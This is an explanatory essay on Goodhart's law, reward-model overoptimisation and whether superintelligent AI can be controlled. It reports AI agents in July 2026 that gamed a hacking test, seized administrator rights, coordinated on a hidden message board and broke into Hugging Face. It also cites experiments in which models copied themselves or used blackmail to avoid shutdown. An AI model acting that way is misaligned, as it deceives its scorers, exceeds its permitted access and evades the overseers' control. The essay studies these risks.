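# Goodhart's law, understanding and the control of superintelligent AI: the arguments and the evidence

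## The two arguments and what they mean by control and understanding

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It comes from the economics of central banking, and it matters for AI because developers train systems by reinforcing whatever raises a score. The score may come from a test or from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings and used to score another model's outputs. Either score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is what the people in charge want from the system. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for options that score well on the proxy. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls.

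People who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence often start from Goodhart's law. Others start from the idea that nobody can control what they do not understand. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. *The Problem* (2024), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, defines it more strictly as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities". The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this does little for them because they survive only because people allow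 it.

As of December 2026, no AI system meets either definition, though some are well past the best people in particular domains. MIRI's examples include Go, where AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the game and could outplay every human three days later, and protein structure prediction, where AI systems passed the top human professionals almost as soon as they had caught up with them. AI agents also finish many software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They remain weaker at open-ended work whose results a program can't grade, such as taking a research project from a question to a publishable result.

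### Where the arguments come from

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. He mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient, and added that even then people would feel humbled as a species.

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener (1960) made both arguments in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns strategy from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised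 making quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In making the understanding argument, he noted that checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. He warned that human understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance if it is to ward off disaster.

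Goodhart's original claim was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had, until then, the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it to control the economy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He explains there that people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities who set it may ignore this so that they can claim success. Applying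 the law to software that searches for high scores requires further argument. Later work has supplied some by distinguishing four mechanisms of proxy failure, most of which don't require anyone to game the measure.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version omits Goodhart's "tend to", which matters much more in an argument about superintelligence than in a slogan.

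### The argument from proxies

1. People can train and judge an AI system only by proxies for what they want.
2. Strong enough optimisation drives a proxy and the true objective apart.
3. A superintelligence optimises strongly.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will do what people do not want.

The claim that people have only proxies is close to true for most of what they ask of AI, because nobody can write down a formula for good advice or a well-run company. The claim is much weaker for a game of Go or a formal proof, where the score is nearly the same as the goal. So the argument is weakest in several of the domains where AI has already overtaken people.

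The conclusion follows only if we read the claim about strong optimisation in Strathern's way. If proxies only tend to fail, then a superintelligence only tends to do what people do not want, and we would still need to know how often and how badly. A proxy can also diverge from its objective without doing much harm, as when an AI system writes essays that are a little too long because raters liked length. To conclude that the divergence will be catastrophic, we need a reason to think that the things the proxy leaves out will suffer. Russell's reason is that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and cannot anticipate the harm that a machine with superhuman capabilities will do by pursuing an incorrect one on a global scale.

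The argument also skips a step. Its premises are about the score that developers use in training, while its conclusion is about what the finished system does, and none of the premises guarantees that the system will pursue the score. MIRI thinks the system probably won't, and compares training to evolution, which in effect selected humans only for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. On this view, training leaves a system with unpredictable proxies of the training target. Researchers call the gap between what people want and what they reward the problem of outer alignment, and the gap between what they reward and what the system ends up pursuing the problem of inner alignment. MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental. If that is right, the conclusion may still hold,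 but finding a perfect score would not be enough to avoid it.

Unlike MIRI's version, Russell's applies only to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that humans specify. His remedy is to stop building machines on that model.

Russell quotes and responds to critics who attack different steps of the argument. Yann LeCun, then the director of AI research at Facebook, said that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing.

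Russell's answer to LeCun is that a machine cannot achieve its objective while it is off, so staying on becomes a subgoal of nearly any objective. This argument is sound for a machine that pursues a fixed goal over a long period, but weaker for a system that doesn't. The answer to Brooks is that a machine may well recognise a harm, but this won't change its behaviour if its objective leaves the harm out. This shows that such a machine is possible. Brooks's objection keeps some force, because if a system accurately represents what people want, developers could try to train it to act on that representation. But the training would need a measured signal, which would again be a proxy for what people want.

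### The argument from understanding

1. To control a system, people must understand it.
2. People will not understand a superintelligence.
3. Therefore people will not be able to control a superintelligence.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is this argument's most prominent defender. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and presents this as provable. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a later essay by Yampolskiy and a co-author, says that control would require tools for explaining an AI system's choices, predicting them, and verifying the explanations and predictions. It adds that today's systems are black boxes, and that nobody can consistently predict what specific actions a superintelligence would take, even knowing its ultimate goals. An opinion article in Scientific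 American concludes more bluntly from Yampolskiy's work that if people can neither understand how AI works now nor predict what it will do, they have no hope of controlling it as it gets smarter.

Much of the evidence for the second premise concerns how AI systems work internally. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then produces a network that does things well for reasons nobody can fully trace. These statements leave open whether people can predict what a system will do, or tell afterwards whether it did the job.

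The word "understand" therefore needs splitting, since the argument is valid only if it has the same sense in both premises. Four abilities commonly go under the name:

- **Predicting** a system's acts before they happen.
- **Explaining** why it did what it did.
- **Checking** whether its results are right.
- **Reading** its internal mechanism.

People can often predict what a system will achieve without being able to predict how. A spectator at a chess match cannot predict the next move of Stockfish, the leading chess program, but can predict that it will beat any human, and can check the result by looking at the board. Even someone who could read every line of the program could not work out its moves without running it.

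"Control" is just as vague. It can mean stopping a system, instructing it, limiting what it can do, or correcting it when it goes wrong. Someone who knows nothing about flying can hire a small plane and instruct its pilot to go to Lisbon.

| Sense of control | What the passenger can do | What the passenger must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Name Lisbon as the destination | Nothing about flying |
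| Bound | Allow only enough fuel for Lisbon and a reserve | How far the plane can go on that fuel |
| Correct | Ask the pilot to turn when a map shows the wrong coast | How to check the route during the flight |
| Stop | Refuse to board; in the air, ask the pilot to land | How to tell in time that something is wrong |

"Control requires understanding" is false here if understanding means reading the mechanism, since the passenger gets to Lisbon without access to the pilot's brain. It is also false if understanding means predicting each movement of the controls. It is true if understanding means being able to check the course, at least for correction, because a passenger with no map and no window cannot correct a wrong course.

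People need some understanding of an AI even to stop it, because they have to know when to do so. According to Russell, "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply that AI researchers give, but Wiener had already explained the problem with it. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because they get no signal that their body is tipping over. Similarly, people may have a switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. Russell adds that a superintelligence would have thought of the switch and taken steps against it.

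The pilot example also makes ignorance look safer than it may be with a superintelligence. The passenger's ignorance is harmless largely because the pilot wants to land alive too, and because examiners who understand flying have licensed the pilot. A superintelligence might come with neither assurance. The example does show that the argument depends on whether people can check a superintelligence's results. The conclusion is hard to resist if they will be unable to tell in time whether those results are good, but it does not follow if they lose only the ability to read the system's mechanism or foresee its every step.

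### Control, oversight and getting what one wants

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight" by timing and purpose, though policy documents often use the terms interchangeably. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight is either part of governance or happens after the event, and often works through detection, repair and incentives. For AI, oversight mainly means detecting a system's unwanted behaviour or properties by auditing, monitoring or investigation, while control is the ability to keep the system's effects within limits people set, and to correct or stop it. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to expose its faults, is oversight, but fixing those faults requires control.

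The distinction changes how much people need to understand, and when. A car's fuel injector works too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers control it by building strict limits into it. They have to understand the injector and every situation in which the limits must hold beforehand, but nobody has to understand what it is doing at a given moment. Manheim and Homewood argue that people cannot design such limits where the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained, at least until researchers find ways to build reliable models of the world with provable claims. This supports the understanding argument, since a superintelligence would presumably be useful for exactly the tasks whose scope nobody can describe in advance.

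Oversight requires that the overseer can recognise a failure. A second reviewer can help when the first misses an error through carelessness, but more review does not help if none of the reviewers understands that kind of failure. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, where even the software's developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Watching the changes as they happen is pointless, but automatic tests or a formal guarantee can check the results without anyone following how the system reached them.

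Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that the debate has fixed on the wrong object. Much of the literature, they find, treats loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI itself. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account it takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them;
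- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals fit the overall ones.

The passenger who arrived in Lisbon was in control in this sense, no matter who flew the plane. People might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They might also lose it through disruption caused by AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI gained control of anything. Both numbered arguments are about control over the AI system, so neither settles whether people would keep control in this wider sense.

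### How the two arguments fit together

Each argument is much weaker alone. If proxies fail but people can see them failing, as central bankers could see that their monetary targets had stopped working, then a superintelligence's drift from what people want is a fault to repair. If people cannot understand a superintelligence but its aims match theirs, they are in the passenger's position, and their ignorance may do them no harm. The danger comes from the combination, in which the system drifts from what people want and they either fail to notice or cannot correct it.

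The time available to developers also matters. MIRI holds that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try, with little chance to learn from mistakes. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that three years of near-human AI before obvious superintelligence would make the outcome much more complicated to analyse. Failures would be visible during that period, and people could work on correcting them.

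The two arguments also meet in checking, the kind of understanding that control most needs, because a check is usually a measurement. An auditor's score or a monitor's alarm is a proxy for what people care about, and once developers train against it, it becomes a target subject to Goodhart's law. MIRI argues that rejecting AI systems during training for showing dangerous patterns of thought could drive such thoughts "underground" and make the warning signs harder for developers to see. A check avoids this problem to the extent that passing it is the same as being right. A formal proof comes close to meeting this standard, unlike a human rater's approval of a long, clever answer.

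## How a proxy fails under optimisation: the equations and a reward-model experiment

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms of proxy failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from measurement error. The option with the highest score tends to have both a high true value and a large upward error. In an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder, where each bidder's guess is off by a random amount, the winner will usually have guessed too high. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

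Extremal failure occurs when a search reaches conditions unlike those in which people checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge can be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds above its design range, so its readings stop tracking the damage in the worst storms.

Causal failure occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them in the register, but the pupils learn nothing from it.

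In adversarial failure, someone else responds to the measure in their own interest. According to a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a more recent case, some AI agents cheated on a test in July 2026.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the technical-explanation website Arbital, also starts from the auction. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The curse is that a powerful system searching for high values of a proxy U tends to find the places where U overstates the true value V. The system does not have to be hostile, because a search for high scores favours overstated ones. A more powerful system searches more options, so it finds rarer and larger overstatements, including loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

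This explains why the gap between U and V grows, but the argument from proxies holds only if V itself stalls or falls. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample from Garrabrant in which choosing the option with the highest proxy score is best.

### When error halves the gain, and when it removes it

A version of the counterexample takes only a few lines. Suppose the true value V of each option and the error E in measuring it are independent of each other, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is their sum:

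U = V + E

V and E contribute equally to the spread of U, so on average half of a high score is value and half is error:

expected V, given U = U/2

The highest-scoring of 1,000 options will score about 4.6 on the proxy and be worth about 2.3, whereas an option picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The highest-scoring of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. More optimisation keeps increasing the value, but by less than it increases the score. Noisier measurement makes the gain in value smaller, but it remains a gain. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, a tenth of the score is value on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is worth about 1.

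The result depends on the error being independent of the value. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions where it is not. Five are worth 10 each, and people's estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The estimates are all unbiased, but one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore yields about −17 on average, while choosing at random would yield −5.

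The outcome also depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are vanishingly rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are uncommon but occur often enough to dominate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that as the score an option must reach rises, the expected true value of the options that reach it can fall back to the average of all options. This happens when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail.

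To see why, suppose V is distributed as before, but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. An error above 20 then occurs in one option in 8,000, while a true value above just 6 occurs in about one in a billion. An option that scores 20 almost certainly does so because of a large error, so its score is hardly any evidence about its value.

| Proxy score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
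|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The whole gain from optimisation is lost, but the chosen options are no worse than random ones. For optimisation to make them worse than random, something else has to be wrong, such as the link between error and value in Arbital's ten actions.

Developers usually try to limit the effect of reward-model errors by penalising a system during training for moving away from the model it started as. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 5.9. The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. With the error distribution above, a model could produce an output with an error over 1,000 one time in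 a hundred, which would add about 15 to its average score with a divergence of only 0.15. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen score and any divergence above zero, some model has a higher average score and a smaller divergence. Training may not find such a model, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow.

They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best of these one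 time in a hundred would have required a divergence of 13.35 and added only about 0.03 to the score, so a system trying to exploit the error would gain very little for that much divergence.

The scores had light tails, which is moderately good news about reward models of that generation. It suggests that the errors had light tails too, but does not prove it, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Rewards that come from the world rather than from a trained model may behave differently. For example, if an AI system trades shares and its reward is the profit, that reward is naturally heavy-tailed.

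### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail with no measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values. Each has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can specify only some of the attributes to a machine, which then raises those as far as it can.

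Their basic theorem has a short proof. Suppose the machine has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so it had not reached its best score. Any state that optimisation settles on must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

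Suppose a hospital has 16 nurses, of whom x work on getting patients seen quickly and y on caring for them well. Both matter, with diminishing returns, so the true value is √x + √y. The managers measure only speed, so the proxy is x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 |

Moving the first four nurses helps, because too few were working on speed. Moving the next four undoes the improvement, and by the end the hospital is about a quarter worse than at the start. The proxy measures x perfectly throughout. Up to x = 8, the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone comparing them would have had no reason to distrust the proxy.

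Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but users have limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise for revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true value rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the proxy contains.

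They also give a condition, compactness, for when a large loss is certain. Roughly, it means that no amount of one good can make up for an endless decline in another. It holds if and only if optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. Suppose the hospital starts with one nurse on speed, four on care and eleven idle, which gives a true value of 3. Putting all 16 on speed raises the true value to 4. Patients are better off even though the managers have ignored care completely, because care cannot fall below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies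 can fail in those cases too.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every state that is truly best, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Then maximising the proxy never gives the best result.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Then maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

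The hospital that starts with x = 4 meets both conditions, since its starting arrangement is worth 5.46 and no arrangement with y = 0 is worth more than 4. The hospital with idle nurses meets only Minimal Balance.

The argument from proxies lacked a reason to expect harm. Actual Balance supplies one and makes it easier to judge case by case. The condition is plausible when a proxy used to run a country omits clean air, but false for the score in a game of Go. It also concerns only the end of optimisation. Neth stresses that the theorems give no rate, so they leave open whether true value starts to fall early or long after anyone would have stopped optimising.

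### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the downturn comes in language models. Working at OpenAI, they used models of the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than current systems. Measuring the true objective with human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a model:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Its score was, by definition, the true objective.
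2. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score as they went.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

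best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the later losses. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has lost its whole gain at e times that distance (about 2.7 times). A small overshoot therefore loses little, but a large one can lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

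As the proxy models got larger, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the largest proxies did barely better than chance.

The size of the language model being optimised matters more for an argument about superintelligence, because it bears on whether a more capable system exploits a proxy harder. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the idea that capability automatically makes proxy failure worse. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues warned that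 their curves might not hold for systems that can.

They traced the two coefficients to different mechanisms. Regressional failure would reduce the early gains, as in the U/2 example, but could not make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

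This fits with what Kwa and colleagues found later. They had proved that true value should not fall when the error is light-tailed and independent, and the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Their preferred explanation for the fall in Gao's experiment is that the errors were not independent, because the responses that the proxy overrated most also had features that the gold model scored badly. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

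Later work has extended the result and partly replaced its formulas. A 2024 study by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled the largest gap by working out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the greatest gain in true reward that any method can achieve grows roughly as

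√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K passes about log M, the data contain no more information about what people prefer, and further optimisation cannot add to the gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward, and it still fitted well when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The slow growth matters more in practice, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

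Both experiments are limited because the gold model is itself a neural network trained on human ratings. They measure how far a proxy drifts from that model, but not how far human ratings drift from what people want. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues is further limited because they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model against the proxy.

### Does an unknown breaking point call for a limit?

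Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build on such results to argue that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No trained system perfectly satisfies the objective its developers set, because networks, data and computing time are finite.
2. The objective is in any case only a proxy for what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps of this kind can make true value fall.
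4. Nobody can tell in advance where the fall begins.
5. Therefore developers need a principled limit on optimisation.
6. Without a limit, increasingly capable agents will resist correction, and people will lose control of them.

The opening premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't specify how far a system falls short of its objective. An image classifier that mislabels a single photograph already fails to satisfy its objective perfectly.

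Maier and colleagues base their claim that strong optimisation can make true value fall on mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-authors, which distinguishes three outcomes. If the true value has a heavier tail than the gap between proxy and goal, optimisation stays useful. As the gap's tail becomes heavier by comparison, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful outcome a plausible default, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But having many such dimensions does not show that the gap has a heavy tail. Many small, independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, although a single heavy-tailed error among them would make the total heavy-tailed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. The experiments with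 gold models are better evidence that strong optimisation can reduce true value, since true reward fell in them whatever the tails were like.

Not knowing where a proxy breaks does not by itself justify a fixed limit on optimisation. A doctor who does not know how much of a drug a patient can tolerate can raise the dose gradually and watch for side effects, as long as the doctor will notice harm in time to reverse it. Setting a fixed limit also requires some of the knowledge that Maier and colleagues say nobody has. They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but leaving a margin requires a rough idea of where the breaking point is. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate for one kind of proxy, since it relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data.

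The argument is much stronger if the harm is irreversible or invisible until it is too late, just as raising a dose gradually is a bad method if the first overdose kills. Maier and colleagues say that loss of control would be irreversible, so their argument depends mostly on this premise, which comes from its last step.

Goodhart's law alone does not justify that step. Maier and colleagues also explicitly assume that capable agents with almost any goal will tend to preserve themselves, as Russell argued, and to seek resources. Without that tendency, developers can withdraw a system whose true value has started to fall. Neither the hospital example nor the reward-model experiment involves a system resisting correction. Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown, but they also cite philosophers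 who deny that the tendency is inevitable. Whether people would lose control depends much more on who is right about this tendency than on the shape of the proxy curve.

### Stopping early, better proxies and bounded optimisation

Early stopping works if somebody can see the true value, or at least whether it is rising or falling. Gao and colleagues could easily find the peak in their experiment because they could read the gold score, and stopping there would have kept the whole gain. They also tried penalising divergence from the starting model. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and only ended the process sooner, much as early stopping would have.

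Outside the laboratory there is no gold score, so developers have to collect fresh human judgements. Neth warns that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, that true value may be falling for unrelated reasons, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off. The fresh judgements also have to stay out of training, or they become another target. These problems are manageable for a chatbot whose answers people can read and compare, but they get harder as tasks get longer and their effects become more difficult to trace.

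Better proxies postpone the fall, as larger reward models and more data did in the 2022 experiment. Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust responses on which the models disagree. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Another option is to retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve for reinforcement learning that splitting the process into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed the same from round to round, but they did not test this.

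Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the idea of updating the proxy furthest. In their model, a person who keeps changing which attributes the machine optimises can steer it to the best achievable state, provided the person chooses the attributes to which true value is currently most and least sensitive and the machine leaves the others alone. Neth objects that this assumes people can measure every attribute and its importance, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but a weaker one of updating a proxy in practice, because people who notice that patients are complaining about their care can add a measure of care without knowing exactly how much it matters.

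People probably can't find a perfect proxy for most of what they want. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy "unhackable" if, roughly, raising it can never lower the true reward. They found that, apart from trivial cases, an unhackable proxy must rank all possible behaviours exactly as the true reward does.

A system could instead treat its objective as uncertain and keep learning what people want. Arbital accepts that this is the obvious thing to try, but argues that it moves the problem to defining what the system should learn. For example, developers might define human values as whatever human brains most want. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about their values. Once it can scan a brain, it may conclude that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition, and it will then have no reason to listen to protests. Uncertainty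 therefore protects people only until the system has learned enough to resolve it. The example assumes that the definition is badly wrong and that nobody can correct it, so it shows a risk of one design but doesn't prove that learning what people want must fail.

Bounded optimisation limits the reward or the search. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure they describe. Researchers who train AI on Atari games already clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. An AI share trader with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to prefer the smaller loss. Arbital proposes "mild optimization", in which a system does not push its objective as far as it can, but adds that any imperfection in the definition of "mild" could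 become a loophole.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), makes the most general case for a ceiling. They study an agent that knows its environment well and pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of two robots. One acts at random, so it falls over and does neither good nor harm. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces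 valuable results.

This theorem supports Maier and colleagues' conclusion without assuming that the breaking point is unknown. It applies to agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast such scores with objectives that judge an agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. They add that much of the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things that people do not know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. So the theorem would not apply to a system trained only on human examples, but its developer would give up much of the reason for building a superintelligence.

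## AI agents that gamed a test and broke into another company, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI tried to deceive a scorer and, in the process, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a person directing each one. In the reward-model experiments, true value fell even though nothing was trying to deceive the scorer.

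The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a piece of software and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It kept the agents in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. It also ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because it would learn little about a model's hacking skill if the model refused to hack.

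The agents ran on two models, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Most used an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also publicly available with more safeguards.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. The agent reasoned about the task at length, then tried and failed to get onto the internet. On May 12 another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had got onto the internet,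 and at about that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over a service that many of OpenAI's research systems shared. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on July 4, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. Investigators then discovered how much control the agents had gained. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its tests on July 7.

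On July 8, agents got onto the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI later invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to study what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

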